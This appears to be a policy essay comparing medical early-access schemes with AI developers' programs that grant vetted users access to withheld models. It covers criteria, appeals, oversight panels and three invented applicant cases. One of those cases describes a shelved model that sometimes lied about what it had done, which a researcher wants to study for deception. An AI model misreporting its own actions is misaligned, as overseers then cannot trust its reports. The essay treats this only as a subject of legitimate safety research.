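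US health authorities recommend lifelong monitoring for people who receive animal transplants, and storing samples for 50 years, in case an infection appears long afterwards. They also advise recipients not to donate blood and to warn close contacts, such as sexual partners, who may need monitoring themselves.

This puts unusual limits on consent. A participant in medical research can normally withdraw at any time, but someone with a pig organ cannot leave the monitoring without putting others at risk. In practice, though, doctors would find it hard to force a healthy recipient to keep giving blood samples for 30 years.

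Unlike a transplant recipient's partner, who knows about the transplant and can take precautions, the people whom a misused AI model might harm have no warning. An AI developer can cut off a user's access in seconds, faster than any surgeon could remove a transplanted heart, but it cannot recall a dangerous design that the user has already copied.

Pig breeders also try to remove the danger before the transplant. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston gave Richard Slayman a kidney from a pig in which scientists had inactivated 59 copies of a virus built into its DNA. A developer does something similar when it lets an approved biologist use a model for protein design but still blocks its help with viruses. This protects strangers even if the biologist is careless or dishonest.

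### Antibiotics and shared resistance

Antibiotics harm other people more slowly. Each use can favour bacteria that survive the drug, and those bacteria can spread to patients who never took it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that resistant infections kill more than 35,000 Americans a year. The patient's consent does not cover this harm, and the patient's doctor has little reason to consider it.

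Hospitals therefore run antibiotic stewardship programs, which involve someone besides the prescribing doctor in the decision. For certain drugs, a doctor must get approval from an infection specialist before the pharmacy will supply them. For others, a pharmacist or specialist reviews the prescription after two or three days and may recommend a narrower drug or an earlier stop. The World Health Organization also lists "Reserve" antibiotics that doctors should save for infections other drugs cannot treat.

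Antibiotic stewardship is a closer match for exceptional access than most drug regulation, because it is based on both one patient's need and the total effect of everyone's use. A developer could take a similar approach by expecting applicants to try the public model first, unblocking only the field they need, and checking after a few weeks whether they still need the access.

A hospital can make mistakes, study its records and improve, because each unnecessary prescription does very little damage. A bad decision about a withheld model, however, will usually do no damage but could occasionally do an enormous amount, so a developer may have a long run of good results without learning whether its vetting works.

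### Whether drug-style approval suits AI

If strangers bear the risk, a public regulator may seem the natural one to decide, as the FDA does for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether this could work for the most advanced models. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Companies have a reason to behave well because they will need the same regulator's approval for their next product.

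Their first difficulty is defining what the regulator would approve. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took it. But a customer can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools, which may change its risks. Evidence about one version might then be little help in assessing another.

Approval before release may also come too late, because a withheld model can still be dangerous if a thief copies its weights. Drugs that fail their trials pose less of this risk, since few people would want to steal them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve large training runs or the data centres that store the models.

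Risk is also harder to measure for advanced AI than for drugs. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and know how to detect it and estimate its likelihood. Regulators may be unable to estimate the probability of a harm from advanced AI, or even to imagine the harm. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, to the financial stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

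They also doubt that a regulator could enforce its rules. Developers share little about their models, and a company could move its work to a country with weaker laws. Because harm from AI can cross borders, one country's approval system would protect its people only partly. For example, a refusal by an American regulator would not have kept the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3 from publishing the model's weights.

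Carpenter and Ezell themselves make the strongest reply, which is that the FDA acquired its present powers and methods over time. The 1906 drug law gave the government no veto over new medicines, and the later rules on safety and effectiveness followed advances in pharmacology and statistics. The system still has gaps. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

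Some features of the AI industry could also make regulation easier. Training an advanced model takes so much computing power that data centre operators may be able to detect it. If the cost keeps the number of leading developers small, a regulator could watch all of them. Lax rules abroad would not necessarily lower standards, since European drug regulation moved towards the stricter American approach. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for drug-style approval may not exist yet, but that policymakers could create them through experiment.

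Several of their objections are weaker for exceptional access than for general release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep one approved version unchanged, identify users, record how they use it, and stop the service if something goes wrong. A regulator could also monitor 200 vetted laboratories much better than a billion members of the public.

Catastrophic risk remains hard to measure. Carpenter and Ezell warn that learning by experience may fail if the worst harm comes early and is hard to reverse. A developer can learn about stolen passwords, careless users and classifiers that block the wrong questions by running a small access program. But it would have to make tens of thousands of grants to learn much about a disaster that happens once in 10,000 grants, and the disaster would probably have happened by then.

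## Criteria for granting and refusing access

Lawmakers and regulators designed most rules on early access to medicines to protect the patient, whereas AI developers designed their access rules mainly to protect people other than the user. The two sets of rules still overlap enough to compare. This table has no column for patients who want a withheld model because no developer offers them a way to get access.

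| | Expanded access, single patient | Right to try | Large medical programs | Biology programs | Cyber programs | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A licensed doctor | A patient, with a doctor | Doctors in the US; the company in France | Vetted teams (Anthropic); organisations (OpenAI) | Organisations; individuals for lower tiers | Groups the developer chooses |
| Need | Serious disease, no satisfactory alternative, no trial | Life-threatening disease, approved treatments exhausted, no trial | Usually no suitable treatment | A legitimate research purpose | Authorised security work | A safety question that needs inside access |
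| Who decides | Company, FDA and IRB | Doctor and company | Regulators and company | Developer, with a US government role at Anthropic | Developer, with the US government for Anthropic's top tier | Developer |
| Whose consent | Patient or parent | Patient or representative | Patient | User accepts the terms | User accepts the terms | Both sides negotiate terms |
| Conditions | Agreed treatment plan | Limit on price | Shared protocol | Approved work only; monitoring | Secure login; permission to test systems | Confidentiality; some redactions |
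| Time limit | Usually one course of treatment | None in the Act | Often until approval | Six months or a year (Anthropic) | None stated | Fixed for some, such as Apollo |
| Reporting | Serious reactions; final summary | Yearly, to the FDA | From side effects only to full data on each patient | Misuse within 24 hours (OpenAI) | No report on results required | Public reports from most |
| Appeal | None if the company refuses | None if the company refuses | No standard route for a patient | No independent appeal described | Reapply, in some cases | None over access |

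Applicants on every route must give a reason for an exception, and most need a doctor, employer or university to take responsibility for them. The routes differ more on whether applicants must show that the existing alternatives are inadequate. A patient must usually have run out of satisfactory treatments, but a biologist applying to OpenAI need not show that the public model is inadequate for her work. Anthropic's top cyber tier comes closest to the medical rule, because applicants must explain what they cannot do in the tier below.

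In the AI programs, the developer weighs the risk to other people, and usually no outside body can refuse access. Unlike the FDA, Anthropic's biology program publishes no approval figures.

### What published proposals would require of developers

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) argued that developers were making access decisions case by case, with little evidence or explanation. For example, OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding which parties to trust.

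One proposal is for each developer to adopt a "Responsible Access Policy". The developer would test what a model can do under different kinds of access, such as chat or fine-tuning, and assess the skills and resources of each type of user. It would also state in advance when it would extend or withdraw access. If the evidence was unclear, it could first let one group use the model for a sustained period under close monitoring. The developer would publish a summary of the policy.

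*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) recommended that developers extend their safety tests to different kinds of access within six months, and publish criteria for granting access, withdrawing it and never granting it within a year. It also recommended that governments later consider making such policies compulsory and how to help people who lose access they relied on. Even Anthropic, a relatively open developer, missed the one-year target, as its detailed cyber criteria appeared in October 2026.

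Both papers are mostly about groups of users. A developer could follow their recommendations and still refuse a particular virologist without telling her why.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require developers to keep the most capable systems behind hosted services or access agreements. Users would have to show a legitimate need, and the developer would check their identity, log their use and be able to revoke their access. The proposal also sets a capability limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system, so no applicant could be granted access above it, however strong their need.

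*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model but get minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internals and get comprehensive information. The paper treats the length of access separately, which is sensible because full access for two days may be less useful than partial access for two months. A developer that used these levels would have to say exactly what it was offering, though the levels don't entitle anyone to access.

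Granting access may not lead to any research. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten academic AI programs, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Six did not specify how long access lasts, and seven reported nothing about use or results beyond the number of awards. Most of the programs offer credits, ordinary subscriptions or computing power, so the findings apply more to academic access in general than to withheld models.

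Lavinda also describes trying to use an award of 25 subscriptions at a US university. University policy required approval even for free AI tools, and 18 days after the request, the only response was an automated ticket. This is one case, but a developer that only counts awards would not see such a delay. Lavinda wants programs to report how many recipients start using the tools, how long this takes and whether they continue.

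Other proposals would take some control away from developers. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, call for public rules on early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The rules would be modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw gives the maker time to fix it before publishing. They would cover who is eligible, what participants must do, who gets access first, who coordinates the process and who enforces it. Comcast runs communications networks and could expect to qualify, so its employees have an interest in the outcome. But they are right that no single developer knows all the software that power companies, banks and telephone networks depend on.

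*Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, proposes that US law require an independent evaluation before any frontier model is released. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to block or release a model would have a time limit and be reversible.

### A candidate set of criteria

The following criteria draw on what worked and what went wrong in the medical and AI cases. No developer or regulator has adopted them as a set.

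1. The applicant has a need that public models cannot meet. This adapts the expanded access rule on alternatives. Applicants could submit questions that the public model blocked or answered badly.
2. The expected benefit justifies the risk to other people. Pig-organ transplants are the closest medical case. The test applies to the whole program as well as to each request.
3. The applicant gets the least access that suffices. Anthropic's code scanner is an example, since customers get patches but cannot prompt Mythos.
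4. The user is competent and accountable. Expanded access relies on a licensed doctor, and Anthropic asks professional hackers for evidence of both their skill and their permission to test a system.
5. Access does not damage safety testing. Expanded access to ddI may have slowed the trials that patients needed. An AI developer should not cut its tests short to let someone in early, or move the staff who run them to serving applicants.
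6. The grant has a fixed term. Anthropic's biology grants expire, and hospitals recheck some antibiotic prescriptions.
7. Someone records the outcome. The American convalescent plasma program could not show whether the treatment worked. For AI, the record should include failed projects, security incidents and refused applications.
8. A refused applicant gets reasons and can appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Josh Hardy's family could appeal only to the public.

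OpenAI's cyber program, now part of a product suite called Daybreak, shows why applicants need the last of these. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. It also says it removed some people's access after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

In a forum thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that OpenAI rejected him even though the identity check had succeeded. Anthropic had approved him at once, and OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team. He suspected a bug, but support told him the program allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now lets some applicants try again. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason to refuse him, but no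 one outside the company could find out whether it did.

A developer can explain why it refused access without helping impostors. For example, it can tell an applicant that it could not confirm her employer, while keeping its methods for detecting forged documents confidential.

### Three invented requests

#### A virologist working on a vaccine

A university virologist wants to weaken a mosquito-borne virus enough to use it in a live vaccine. She asks which mutations would make the virus harmless but still able to provoke a strong immune response. Fable sends the question to a fallback model, whose answer is too general to use.

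She has a good case for needing access, and OpenAI lists vaccine development among its approved uses. But a list of mutations that weaken a virus also shows which parts make it dangerous. For a virus that spreads through the air, the developer would have to be much more confident that nobody would misuse the answer.

The developer should approve part of the request. The researcher could use the model directly to analyse her laboratory data and predict immune responses, while a biosecurity reviewer checks any proposed mutations before she sees them. Her university's biosafety officer would confirm that the laboratory can handle the virus safely.

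A fixed term makes the outcome harder to record if her animal tests outlast it. Lavinda's experience suggests that getting university approval could also use up part of the term. The term should therefore start when the university clears the project, and she should have to report the results even after her access ends.

Giving the applicant full reasons for a refusal could be dangerous. If the reviewer withholds three mutations, a detailed explanation might reveal to her, or to someone who steals her email, what makes them useful to an attacker. She should get a summary, and an appeal panel should see the full reasons.

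#### A volunteer who maintains widely used software

A volunteer maintains a file-compression library that runs on hundreds of millions of phones and servers. An automated scan has reported 60 possible flaws in it. He has no budget and can work on them only in the evenings, so he wants to use a strong model to identify which flaws are real and help him write patches.

Under Anthropic's rules, he could apply for Defense Access but not for the higher tiers. Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, though on a Pro plan he would have to buy usage credits to use it.

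He would get less from OpenAI. Individuals with a paid plan and a physical security key can apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. But at that tier OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and loosens them only on older models such as GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak Red, the higher tier, is for organisations.

The maintainer could protect more people than almost any other applicant, but his application is weaker because he has no institution to vouch for him. A long record of helpful work does not prove that a maintainer is honest. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, another compression tool. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending about two years winning the trust of the volunteer who ran the project.

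Requiring an employer would make applicants easier to check, but it would exclude many people who maintain widely used code. A better solution is to let a maintainer use the model only on his own project's code. A dishonest maintainer could already sabotage that code without a model, so granting access would add little danger. An open-source foundation could confirm that he runs the project. The AI developer should then approve him quickly, because attackers may be looking for the same 60 flaws. He could report how many he fixed but withhold the details until users have the patches.

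#### A researcher who wants to study a shelved model

A developer has shelved a model because it sometimes lied about what it had done. A university researcher wants to know whether the model internally represents the truth when it gives a false report. She plans to compare its activations during honest and dishonest answers.

No public model can replace this one, because she wants to study its deceptive behaviour. The danger to other people is fairly low if she works on the developer's servers, in a sealed environment with no internet connection. Her character matters less than the virologist's, since the environment limits what she and the model can do.

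It is hard to decide how little access will suffice. A researcher can count false reports with the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access, but she needs the highest to inspect activations, and she may later need the training records too. The developer should grant access in stages and let her ask for more when her results show that she needs it.

Her study could also interfere with safety testing, even though it is safety research. The engineers who would set up the environment may also be testing the next model. The developer could reasonably make her wait a few weeks for them, but it should set a date and keep the shelved model until then.

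The developer has a stronger self-interested reason to refuse her than to refuse either of the other two applicants, because her paper might embarrass it or show that its tests missed something. She therefore needs a right to publish, subject to narrow security redactions, and an appeal that the developer does not control.

When the criteria conflict, the risk to other people should come first, because they have no say in the decision. A request that puts them at too much risk should be refused even if the need is strong or the record of outcomes is good. Most other problems are reasons to change the terms of access before considering refusal. The virologist can work through a reviewer, the maintainer can find someone to vouch for him, and the researcher can wait for an engineer.

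### Who should decide

A developer can handle most requests faster than anyone else because it knows what the model can do and can monitor the people who use it. Sending the maintainer's request to a committee would waste time he needs to write patches. But a developer is a poor judge of a request from a commercial rival, a major customer or a researcher who wants to examine its failures.

An independent committee would have less reason to favour anyone, and CompAC showed that such a committee can advise a drug company within days. A committee on AI access would need experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI safety, and members who represent the public. It would still depend on the developer for most of its information, and would probably not know if an applicant had links to a foreign weapons program.

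The workload would be manageable if the committee saw only the difficult cases. Suppose a developer receives 2,000 applications a year and sends the most difficult tenth to the committee, where three members each spend ten hours on every case. That is 6,000 hours a year, or three to four full-time staff.

A government can act on behalf of the people who might be harmed, and it has intelligence that neither a company nor a committee can get. Anthropic already reviews every application for its top cyber tier in collaboration with the US government. But officials gave applicants little guidance in the summer of 2026, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says they developed their framework with no apparent legal basis beyond pressure on developers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving from open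 politics into national security.

Governments also have their own interests. They may favour domestic companies or want a powerful hacking tool for their spies. A virus or cyberattack can cross borders, so many of the people at risk would be foreigners, to whom the government is not accountable.

The best arrangement would divide decisions among developers, an independent panel and the government. Developers would handle routine requests under published criteria. The panel would hear appeals and review high-risk projects, requests from the developer's competitors and requests to study the developer's failures. The government would set limits on the most dangerous capabilities and could block access on national security grounds. It would have to give the panel its reasons in confidence, and the block would expire unless officials renewed it, much as Third Way proposes for decisions on releasing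 models.

The panel should have more power over some requests than others. The virologist should need approval from both the developer and the panel, because a mistake could hurt strangers. The panel should be able to overrule the developer on the study of the shelved model once security specialists agree that the environment is safe, because the main remaining risk is then to the developer's reputation.

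A developer could commit in advance to accept the panel's decisions, as part of the kind of policy Kembery and Reed propose. Such a commitment is conceivable, since Anthropic has already given up its veto over what METR publishes about its risks. But the developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to commit, and binding them would probably require a law.
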